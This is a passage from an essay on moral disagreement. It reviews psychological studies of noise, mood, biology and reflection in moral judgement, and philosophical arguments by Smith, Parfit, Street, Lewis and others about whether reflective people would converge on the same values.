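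The psychologist Alexander Todorov and his colleagues at Princeton had people rate punishments for ten injury cases, then repeat the ratings a week later. Taste was again the largest source of disagreement. They found that it was also the largest when people rated how trustworthy faces looked, with leniency second and occasion last. They call this pattern "consistency without consensus". Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call their own conclusion about the importance of taste tentative because few researchers have had people make the same moral judgement twice.

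### Mood

These studies suggest that everyday changes of mood matter less than lasting differences between people. In Hönekopp's experiments, people rated faces on two days. A good mood that raised all of someone's ratings on one day would have contributed to a component that made up only 2 to 3 percent of the variance. American asylum judges are 19 percent less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous two cases. That effect is troubling, but differences between judges can be much larger. In one Miami courthouse, one judge granted asylum to 88 percent of applicants and another to 5 percent.

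Everyday moods are often mild, however, and a strong feeling might affect judgements more. Psychologists have tested this most often with incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to the act people are judging. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, and found that these people condemned acts more severely when the description contained that word. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported similar effects in 2008 with a foul smell and a filthy desk, mainly among people who are highly attentive to their bodies. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 students a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those who had the bitter one judged wrongdoing more harshly.

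Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished, in a 2015 meta-analysis. On average, disgust made judgements more severe by 0.11 standard deviations, which would account for about 0.3 percent of the variance. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. A group of laboratories later repeated the drink experiment with 1,137 people and found no significant effect. Disgust may still influence some judgements a little, but later research has not confirmed the large effects found in the early experiments.

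A good mood may change people's moral judgements. In a 2006 experiment, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno asked 79 participants whether they would push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five other people. Fewer than one in ten people usually say they would, but people who had just watched a cheerful five-minute video were three times as likely to say so. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who describe the experiment, take this to show that a choice which should reflect our deepest values can depend on a video clip. With so few participants, though, the difference comes down to a handful of people's answers.

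These experiments were about condemning or approving of particular acts, so they don't settle whether Ines's gloom makes her cautious. She can still reduce the influence of any one day by judging again on another. When Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either. A second guess made straight away helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped a third as much. Averaging her preferences over several weeks would help Ines in a similar way, but it wouldn't reduce the influence of her stable tastes.

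### Biology

Researchers can use drugs to test directly whether body chemistry affects moral judgement. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. On other days the same volunteers took a placebo or a drug that acts on a different chemical, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken. On citalopram, they were more likely to say it was wrong to harm one person to save several, but only in cases like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game when rejection would cost the other player money.

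The experiment was small, but a larger one that Crockett and colleagues published in 2015 supports the idea that citalopram makes people more averse to causing harm. People could give up money to reduce the number of electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. Those on a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger, compared with 60 and 73 pence on citalopram. The task was different, so this doesn't show that the footbridge result would replicate.

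Drug experiments can show that brain chemistry affects a judgement, but not how much of the ordinary disagreement between people comes from their biology. Twin studies address that question. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' attitudes correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. The gap of 0.2 reflects half of the genetic influence, so researchers double it and attribute 40 percent of the variance to genes. Subtracting that 0.4 from the identical twins' correlation of 0.6 leaves 0.2, so they attribute 20 percent to the family environment. The other 40 percent comes from whatever makes identical twins differ.

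John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing used this method in 2005 to study American twins' attitudes to 28 topics, including the death penalty and school prayer. On average, they attributed about 32 percent of the variance to genes, 16 percent to the family and 53 percent to everything else. Later studies of twins in several democracies also found a genetic influence on political attitudes. This result depends on the assumption that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their attitudes. Genes might influence opinions on the death penalty only indirectly, for example through temperament.

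The evidence about more basic moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, is less settled. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's scores for these concerns were not very stable over time and showed little sign of genetic influence. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later used a different statistical model and found strong genetic influence. Unstable scores make genetic influence hard to detect. If twins answer a questionnaire only once, a careless answer or a bad day makes them look less alike, and the researcher will count that error together with lasting differences between identical twins. In the studies of faces, a second rating solves this problem.

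### Life history

Identical twins can also differ because of experiences that only one of them had, and these seem to matter most for taste in faces. Laura Germine and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in 2015 and attributed differences in taste mostly to experiences unique to each person, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Psychologie Aktuell's *Is beauty really in the eye of the beholder?* adds that the important experiences are not those that children in one family share. A questionnaire about a person's parents, school and religion would therefore miss most of what formed this taste.

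Upbringing seems to matter more for morality. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told people in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Poorer people were more likely to call such acts wrong, while wealthier, better educated people more often found them disgusting but permissible. Social class made more difference than country. But rich and poor people differ in many ways, so the study can't show which of those differences affected their judgements.

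The division of Germany came closer to an experiment, because most people did not choose which side of the border to grow up on. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that people who had lived in the East were more likely than those from the West to want the state to provide for people who are ill, old or unemployed. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. This preference about how a whole society should be outlasted the state that encouraged it. The comparison is imperfect because the two regions already differed in some respects before 1945.

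Personality depends partly on genes and partly on experience. The philosopher Adam Feltz and the psychologist Edward Cokely reported in 2009 that it predicts some philosophical intuitions. They asked people to imagine a world in which earlier events completely determine everything anyone does, and to say whether a murderer in that world acted freely and was responsible. Extraverts were more likely to say yes. Feltz and Cokely reviewed ten years of such studies in 2019 and still found the connection, so it seems to be real, but it is modest.

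Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein note that a correlation of 0.30 between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour counts as high, though it would account for only 9 percent of the variance. Personality, mood and social class each explain a little of why people disagree, but much of the stable disagreement comes from reactions peculiar to one person and one case. A judge might be harsh on a defendant who resembles a criminal from years ago, or gentle with one who looks like the judge's daughter, and barely be aware of the reason. This makes it hard to argue that a particular judgement should be distrusted because of its cause, since usually nobody knows what the cause was.

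### Shared bias

A small personal share doesn't show that people are judging well. In the example with variances of 0.4 for the item, 0.4 for taste and 0.2 for the occasion, suppose all the judges acquire the same prejudice against some of the defendants, and this adds 0.4 to the variance between cases. The personal share then falls from a half (0.4 out of 0.8) to a third (0.4 out of 1.2), so the judges look more objective even though they have become less fair. A bias that affects every case equally doesn't change the variances. If every judge added three years to every sentence, only the average would change.

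To measure how far judges depart from the average sentence for each case, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat that average as if it were just. They acknowledge that this assumption is false, since average sentences may, for example, reflect racial discrimination.

Sunstein gives an example in which the disputed influence is a moral intuition. According to the economic theory of deterrence, a company that was unlikely to be caught should pay a larger penalty if it is, because otherwise breaking the law would be worth the risk. But when researchers varied the chance of detection, the punishments people chose stayed the same, and most people disapproved of officials who took that chance into account. People were punishing according to how outraged they felt. Sunstein considers this a systematic error from a utilitarian point of view. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers should get what they deserve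 could accept the same findings and say that people were right to ignore the chance of detection.

A large personal share does not necessarily come from bad judgement. As Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein point out, when nobody can check the answers, a person who judges better than everyone else looks the same in the data as a person with odd tastes. If one judge out of 208 rejected a prejudice that the other 207 shared, that judge's fairer sentences would count as personal taste.

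## Arguments over whether reflective people would agree

The 207 prejudiced judges might come to agree with the fair one if they thought about it for longer. The studies can't show whether they would, because participants answered only once or twice. Philosophers have mostly relied on argument to address whether there would be convergence, meaning that different people would arrive at the same values after reflection. They disagree partly because they have different views of how reflection works, and partly because they are considering different groups of people and different kinds of agreement.

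### Smith's fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. According to *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999), a fully rational person in Smith's sense has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes using one's imagination, making no mistakes about means and ends, not being depressed or apathetic, and caring whether one's desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions mentions a particular thing that a rational person must want. If opposing cruelty were a condition of being rational, it would be trivial that rational people agree about cruelty.

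Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, recalls why he needed convergence. He wanted morality to be objective without positing any facts that science couldn't study, so he defined what is desirable by what rational people desire. But a person's desires can be coherent and well informed but still idiosyncratic. If what is desirable varied with them, morality would be relative to each person. Smith therefore counted something as desirable only if everyone with coherent, well-informed desires would desire it. This was risky, because if rational people don't converge, nobody has a reason to do anything.

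Smith thought history gave grounds for optimism about moral agreement. In *The Moral Problem*, he points to old disputes over slavery, workers' rights and democracy, in which entrenched opponents gave way. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis, and quotes Smith's remark that "moral argument tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows". His inference works only if argument is what changed people's minds.

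Moral agreement has often had causes other than argument. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), note that many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who compared only the opinions before and after would see growing moral agreement in both cases. Argument also helped end slavery, so the record gives Smith some support, but it is hard to say how much.

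### Tastes and ideals

People differ in some desires that no fact or argument would change. Smith prefers beer to wine, and doesn't expect every rational person to agree. He replies that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He can accept that a good wine bar would give him a reason to go there if he preferred wine, and a wine drinker can accept the same about beer. Maya and Paul agreed about parties in the same way once they treated sensitive ears as part of the situation.

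Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be, so his opposition is an ideal. Rational people would fully converge only if they agreed about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also had the same ideals.

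This is a lot to ask, since many ideals have little to do with morality. Some people want to keep dressing well even if they stop caring how they look, but they don't think that people who dress badly are making a mistake. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, because they are choices about what kind of person to be. The violin maker may feel the same about making violins. If Smith is right, full rationality would have to remove all such ideals or make everyone share them, and it isn't clear which of the conditions on deliberation would do that.

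Ines can test whether her preference for a wild valley is a taste or an ideal by imagining that she had grown up in a town and wanted the valley settled. If she now wants that version of herself to get her way, the preference is a taste, and she and her neighbour may not disagree about anything deeper. If she wants the valley kept wild whatever she might have come to want, the preference is an ideal, and her neighbour's wish for houses is in real conflict with it.

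Sobel also questions why reasons should require convergence. Smith argued that without it, two people discussing whether "there is a reason" to do something would be talking about different things. Sobel answers that both could be talking about one person's reasons, say Anna's, and could be right or wrong about what she would want if she deliberated properly. Smith also argued that a desire someone merely happens to have is arbitrary, and so can't justify anything. But someone who likes chocolate ice cream has a reason to choose it, even though she could have preferred vanilla and been just as rational. Sobel sees nothing confused in the idea that all reasons are like this. So Smith's case assumes that an idiosyncratic desire can't give its owner a reason, which is what his opponents deny.

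*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that Smith's requirement is also easy to defeat, because it demands unanimity. Gilbert Harman had described a successful criminal who profits from robbing people and doesn't care about them. Smith accused such a man of intellectual arrogance for sticking to his opinion when nearly everyone disagrees. But a modest criminal might grant that other people reason as well as he does, make no claim that robbery is desirable, and go on robbing them because he wants the money. If even one such person could be fully rational, desires don't fully converge, so Smith's rule gives him a veto like the one Adler's Pooling Rule gave each spectator.

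Even full convergence might not produce shared preferences about outcomes. Smith counts desires as the same when each person would describe them the same way in the first person. If Ann and Bob each want the larger slice of cake for themselves, their desires match in his sense, though only one can have it. If both want Ann to get it, they want the same outcome, but their desires don't match in his sense. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, sees a tension between Smith's convergence and his acceptance of reasons that depend on who one is, such as a parent's, and proposes to resolve it by extending the first-person form. That may rescue Smith's theory of reasons, but two parents would then count as having converged even if each wanted their own child to get the last place in a lifeboat. Hume's ambitious men, who all want success, likewise have matching desires but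 want different outcomes.

### Two desires that ideal agents might share

Smith still thinks some desires are open to rational criticism, but he now calls his 1994 approach a dead end. His new argument, in *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025), starts from the idea that an agent is something that can find out what the world is like and get what it wants. An ideal agent has both abilities fully and robustly, meaning that it would keep them if circumstances were a little different.

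Smith argues that an ideal agent's abilities must be robust, and that this requires particular desires. A woman who thinks clearly at sixty depends on her younger self, who could have deceived her or ruined her health. If the younger self refrained only because she didn't feel like doing it, the older one's abilities were fragile. So an ideal agent must want to have these abilities in the future and not to interfere with her own later use of them. Other people can also deceive her, obstruct her or fail to help her when she is a child. Smith concludes that ideal agents exist only alongside other ideal agents, all of whom want every agent to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

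Apart from these two desires, ideal agents can want anything, so this version of convergence allows the violin maker's preferences. It does constrain some preferences about the world. Smith counts many animals as agents, so Ines's neighbour would have to consider what lives in the valley before building on it. But he admits that the two desires are vague, both in content and in how they weigh against a person's other desires. He suggests that further reflection might make them precise, and that where it doesn't, people may have to settle on partly arbitrary social rules.

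The argument depends most on the premise that no one can be ideal alone. If a clever tyrant is surrounded by helpful, honest people, his own abilities are well protected. His lack of concern for these people makes their abilities fragile, but not obviously his. Smith can answer that his subjects then aren't ideal, so the tyrant lacks ideal company and isn't ideal either. This follows from Smith's definition, but a tyrant who wanted only to know things and get his way might reasonably ask why he should care about being ideal in that sense.

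### Parfit's ideal conditions

Derek Parfit was a value realist. Kantymir (2016) explains in *Varieties of Objectivity* that Parfit thought people discover truths about what they have reason to do, much as mathematicians discover proofs. The risk of cancer, for example, gives a smoker a reason to stop even if she doesn't care how long she lives. Parfit needed careful people to converge because persistent disagreement would make it hard to believe that humans can recognise such truths, but on his view their convergence does not make anything good.

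In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs in ideal conditions. In these conditions, everyone would know the relevant non-normative facts, use the same normative concepts, understand the arguments and reflect on them carefully, and be free of distorting influences. He didn't claim that people would agree about everything. Some questions may have no definite answer, and people who expect one will keep arguing about them.

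Parfit tried to show that much moral disagreement is shallower than it looks. He argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles. One theory descends from Kant, one from the idea of a social contract, and one from the idea that only consequences matter. He compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. He also devoted a chapter to Friedrich Nietzsche, who praised suffering and so seems to reject the belief, held by nearly everyone else, that suffering is bad. Parfit argued that Nietzsche often used different concepts from ours, and that distorting influences explain some of his stranger claims.

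Whether the convergence claim can be tested depends on the last condition. People who disagree about what is good will often disagree about whether an influence informed someone's judgement or distorted it, as with the woman who went hungry as a child. If we call an influence distorting because it leads away from the right answer, people in ideal conditions will agree by definition. If we count an influence as distorting only when both sides would call it that, the claim is a testable prediction, but a much less certain one.

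Parfit's claim is also about beliefs, and people don't always want what they believe to be best. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Some think a person who judges that she ought to give money away must be at least somewhat motivated to give it, while others think she can sincerely believe this and have no motivation to give. MacAskill and Moorhouse think realists face a problem either way. If realism is true, the correct moral view may be far from anything people now want. People whose moral beliefs would motivate them may avoid learning it, as some of us avoid being lectured about charity, and people whose beliefs don't motivate them may learn it and carry on as before. This second group might then share the normative beliefs Parfit describes without having shared preferences.

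### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street, who directs her Darwinian dilemma at realists like Parfit, holds that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values once those values are consistent. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers people with consistent but bizarre values, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One, borrowed from Gibbard, is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and has no values that conflict with this. John Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass is a gentler example.

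Parfit introduced future Tuesday indifference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about how much the pain will hurt. Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational, because the day on which a pain falls is no reason not to mind it.

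Street thinks we are confident that the man is mistaken because we fail to imagine him properly. We tend to picture an ordinary person who has talked himself into something silly. Such a person would lie awake with dread on Monday night, regret his decision on Tuesday, and choose differently the following week, which would show that his values were in conflict. To imagine a coherent case, we have to suppose that he feels no dread on Monday, draws no lesson afterwards, and keeps to the pattern despite everything he learns about himself. His mind would then be very unlike ours. Street argues that such a man no longer seems clearly mistaken, and that different things matter to him.

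She accepts the same conclusion about Caligula, which is harder to believe. On her view, a perfectly coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people, although everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him. Parfit would say that Caligula has a reason and fails to see it. They agree about Caligula's psychology, so neither can refute the other by pointing to a fact about it.

Her argument assumes that someone could be consistent and fully informed and still value anything at all. If that's true, Smith's original claim fails, because he meant it to cover every rational creature. A claim only about human beings is safer. We know of no one with future Tuesday indifference, and histories of the Roman emperors describe none who reasoned his way to perfectly consistent values. The possibility of such minds is weak evidence of how often two reflective humans would disagree.

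### A probability for convergence

The convergent morality thesis holds that some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would want approximately the same things after idealised reflection. Its proponent presents it as an empirical counterpart to moral realism that people can accept without being realists. The proponent gives it a probability of about 75 percent, up from 60 percent in a draft two years earlier, but describes the figure as non-robust and invites arguments that might change it.

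The case that reflective people would agree begins with how reflection already seems to change people's views. People often reach moral views that they could have defended to their earlier selves. They tend to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a subject for longer, and the reverse is rare. If we had to hand someone control of the universe, we might care more about whether they would work hard to find out what is right than about their current opinions. These intuitions are strongest for mathematics, weaker for morality and weakest for art. They are also stronger for people from similar cultures.

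One reader replied that this shows only that humans share some assumptions and methods, and that conformity could explain the overlap. Another offered support from biology, noting that birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, as octopuses and humans did camera-like eyes. Wings evolved repeatedly because air is the same for everything that flies, so the analogy works for values only if reflective minds all face some common problem. Even then they might solve it differently, just as whales swim by moving their tails up and down and most fish by moving theirs from side to side.

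Societies with different goals could still agree on rules for cooperation. A society that cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staples would both probably forbid theft and share resources sensibly, because widespread theft would reduce how much either could make. But they would never agree about what the resources are for. Morality could likewise combine rules that any society would work out with goals that no reasoning can supply.

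Much of human morality seems to have developed because it helped societies to produce and feed more people. The thesis's proponent thinks that humans are outgrowing this purpose, and if so, sees three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each human ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans agree, for reasons peculiar to humans | 15% |
| Agreement extends beyond humans, to some alien minds | 45% |

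Only the third outcome fits the thesis directly. The 75 percent also includes cases where minds with different values come to share an aim indirectly, by bargaining. If the split held in general, bargaining would have to account for 30 of the remaining 55 percentage points, which means producing a shared aim in more than half of the cases where reflection alone does not.

The second outcome gets a low probability because it seems more complicated. It requires human minds to be close to each other and far from all others, whereas each of the other two outcomes applies one pattern to all minds. That probability looks too low. Humans share nearly all their genes and grow up among other humans, so it would be unsurprising if their values ended up closer to each other's than to an alien's. The probabilities depend heavily on the premise that simple patterns of agreement are more likely, and a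 reader who gives that premise less weight could reasonably assign the second outcome a much higher probability.

### What present agreement predicts

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and some of their moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that this agreement predicts very little, although it can make humans seem to share nearly the same values already.

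One reason people with different values agree is that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, and another thinks that only satisfied preferences do. Both will vote for a hospital, because neither can yet get much of what they want without healthy people. Their agreement may not last once technology allows them to pursue their aims more exactly. The first might then favour a life of uninterrupted bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

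People also have reasons to conform now, since those with unusual moral views can lose friends and trading partners. And hardly anyone has reflected for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. If two people set off from the same spot in directions ten degrees apart, they will be less than two metres apart after walking ten metres, but more than seventeen miles apart after a hundred miles.

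The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Two people who start on opposite sides of a valley and always walk downhill will meet at the river, and defenders of convergence believe that good arguments work like the slope. So the comparison illustrates the disagreement but doesn't settle it, though it does show that closeness at the start is weak evidence of closeness at the end.

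MacAskill and Moorhouse give another argument about where the slope could come from if realism is false. They think it would be odd for a subjectivist, who doubts that any values are objectively correct, to believe in one objectively correct way to reflect. Without one, people would have to choose among corrections for themselves, with the difficulties Carlsmith described, and different people would choose differently.

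Even people who choose the same moral theory would have much left to settle. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences no one has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such choices "free parameters". They doubt that shared human preferences could guide people to the same answers, and compare agreeing to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

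They discuss advanced AI mainly to answer the hope that better thinking would remove these differences. AI advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes and let each person explore millions of years of reflection. But people would start from different values and might choose advisers who shared those values. Many wouldn't want to follow the advice anyway. For example, someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after endless reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

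How much disagreement matters depends on whether only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in an earlier essay. If they are right, two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of experience will each think the other's ideal future loses nearly all of that value. But for someone who would be content with any world in which people are healthy, free and kind to each other, agreement on hospitals and the end of torture covers most of what matters, and the questions left open are details.

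### How wide "we" is

All these arguments are about whether "we" would agree, and the philosopher David Lewis asked who "we" are. He says in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

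On Lewis's account, the size of the group can vary, because people who call something good are claiming as much agreement as they can get away with. A speaker might begin by claiming that all of humanity would value it, retreat to nearly everyone alive today when someone mentions an exception, and retreat again to the people in the room. Nolan (2021) writes in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, in the limit, the speaker may be speaking only for himself.

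Arguments that seem to conflict may therefore be about different groups. A coherent Caligula refutes the claim that every possible rational creature would value kindness, but not the same claim about living humans. Evidence that every human society values kindness would support the claim about humans but do little to support the one about all rational creatures. Smith's 1994 requirement is for agreement among all possible rational creatures. Ines and her neighbour only have to agree with each other, though that may change if someone else wants the valley.

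If "we" includes everyone, one person's disagreement means that nothing is a value. If the speaker may shrink the group until everyone in it agrees, there will always be values, but the agreement shows nothing. In the same way, Maya and Paul were bound to share a ranking once we could keep adding traits until the list contained their names. The claim is worth testing only if the speaker names the group before finding out who agrees.

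### One person and many people

A person might disagree even with themselves, reaching different values on different occasions. In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai published a list of six metaethical alternatives that separates this kind of disagreement from disagreement between people. He applies the alternatives to intelligent beings in general.

| Alternative | One person reflecting twice | Two people reflecting |
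|---|---|---|
| **1.** There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to follow them | Same values | Same values |
| **2.** There are such facts, but they influence only part of each mind | Same moral values | Same moral values, different personal ones |
| **3.** There are no such facts, but there are correct ways to turn confused feelings into preferences | Same values if both attempts are correct | May differ |
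| **4.** There is no correct way, but each person's reflection settles in one place | Same values | May differ |
| **5.** Reflection depends on accidents, such as a cup of coffee or the order of arguments | May differ | May differ |
| **6.** There are no facts even about what is rational | May differ | May differ |

Smith's and Parfit's claims belong near the top of the list. Street's view fits the fourth alternative best, though Ines's eight runs raise the possibility that the fifth is true of some people. The third and fourth look alike in the table, but on the third a person can arrive at stable values and still have the wrong ones because she reflected in the wrong way, whereas the fourth rules out any such further mistake.

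Dai's alternatives describe a mind's values as a whole, but one person's preferences may fit different alternatives. Ines always ranks ending the disease above the monument, and if everyone else does too, that preference seems to fit the first or second row. Given her childhood on the farm, she wants a wild valley however she reflects, and her neighbour's wish for houses may be just as stable, as in the fourth alternative. The talk Ines heard first determines whether she prefers to help people now, as in the fifth.

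Suppose the neighbour's view about present and future people depends on the order of the talks in the same way, and Ines and the neighbour each hear the talks in a random order. They will agree half the time, but Ines would also agree with her own earlier view only half the time if she started again. Their disagreement on this question is like the part of a judge's sentence that varies with the occasion, whereas their disagreement about the valley is like a lasting difference in taste.

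The difference also matters for the 40 percent outcome in which each human ends up with different values. The proponent of the convergent morality thesis suspects that in this case a person who started reflecting tomorrow might end up with quite different values than if they had started today. A reader objected that people's reflected views would surely stay connected to their present culture and background, and that anyone who is partly selfish has more in common with their later self than with a stranger. The proponent is imagining something like the fifth alternative, and the reader something like the fourth. Repeated reflections like Ines's, but by real people, could begin to show which is closer to the truth.

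## Studies of agreement among people who reflect

Researchers have had people reflect on moral questions for a few seconds, an hour or a whole weekend. Most wanted to know whether reflection moves people's answers in a particular direction, rather than whether it brings them closer together. Suppose one person rates an act 2 out of 10 and another rates it 6, and after an hour's thought they rate it 4 and 8. Both have changed their minds, but they disagree as much as before. To find out whether reflection narrows disagreement, we have to compare how spread out people's answers are with and without it.

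### Prompting people to think

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published two experiments on whether reflection changes moral judgements. In one, participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to kill one person to save others in each of three stories. In one story, a submarine is short of oxygen, and the captain can save his crew only by shooting a crewman who is already dying. Some participants first solved puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Paxton and his colleagues expected the puzzles to make people reflect more on the stories.

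People who did the puzzles first found the killings more acceptable, by 0.43 standard deviations. However, later researchers have mostly failed to repeat this result. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, describes attempts by Michael Attie and Joshua Knobe and by Fereday, and adds one with new puzzles, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (The answer is none, because it was Noah's ark.)

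| | People analysed | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, stories first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012** | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| **Attie and Knobe, 2017** | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| **Fereday, 2019** | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| **Pereira, 2024** | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

Across the three later attempts, weighted by size, the puzzles raised the ratings by an average of only about 0.02 points. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014, but in a small study with a different dilemma. In Attie and Knobe's data, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.52 among people who did the puzzles first and 1.50 among the others, so the puzzles didn't reduce disagreement either.

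Experiments like this one may be especially unlikely to replicate. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, part of an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2012 work, both of which failed. One was part of a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. In that project, 28 of the 31 studies that changed what happened in a story replicated, compared with only one of the four that changed the circumstances in which people read it.

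Paxton's other experiment is more relevant to convergence. People read about an adult brother and sister who chose to have sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when people had extra time to think. If that were generally true, reflection would help people favor good arguments over bad ones. But *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications, with 347 and 717 Czech students, in which two minutes of thinking time made no difference to how much more persuasive the strong argument was than the weak one. In the larger replication, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive whether or not people had time to think.

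*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that asking people to think about the reasons for their choices makes their answers depend more on moral norms, such as the rule against killing. It didn't change how much their answers depended on the consequences, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) explains in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Hurrying people made them less willing to sacrifice one person for several in some experiments, more willing in others, and made no difference in others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, concludes that the evidence linking reflection to cost-benefit judgements is much less consistent than psychologists' usual citations suggest.

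### Philosophers

Two minutes is little time to think about incest or killing, so we might learn more from people who have studied moral questions for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, someone can flip a switch to divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The other was the footbridge dilemma, with either a push or a trapdoor.

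In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the same two researchers had found that people who read about pushing before switching were more likely to judge the two acts morally equal. The order of the stories also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to an end as worse than killing someone as a side effect.

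In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each story, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They found that this didn't make the effect smaller. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics, and the effect was no smaller among people who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion about them.

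Philosophers were also no better at ignoring the way a choice is worded. In one example, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that program A will save 200 people, while program B has a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving no one. Others read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under program A. Most people tend to prefer the safe program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers did too, although they had the chance to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent.

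These results suggest that some moral judgements of trained people depend on what they heard first, as Ines's preference for helping people alive now did. The 15-second wait is a weak test of reflection, but people who already had a stable opinion had presumably thought about it for longer. Order effects can also produce agreement. If most philosophy teachers introduce the switch before the footbridge, their students will usually see the cases in the order that makes them seem more different. Philosophers might then agree that the cases differ partly because they took similar courses.

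Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About 63 percent thought one should flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, and 13 percent thought one should not. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge to his death, 56 percent were against pushing and 22 percent were for it. The philosophers agreed much less about general theories. About 37 percent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32 percent favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 31 percent favoured consequentialism, on which only results matter.

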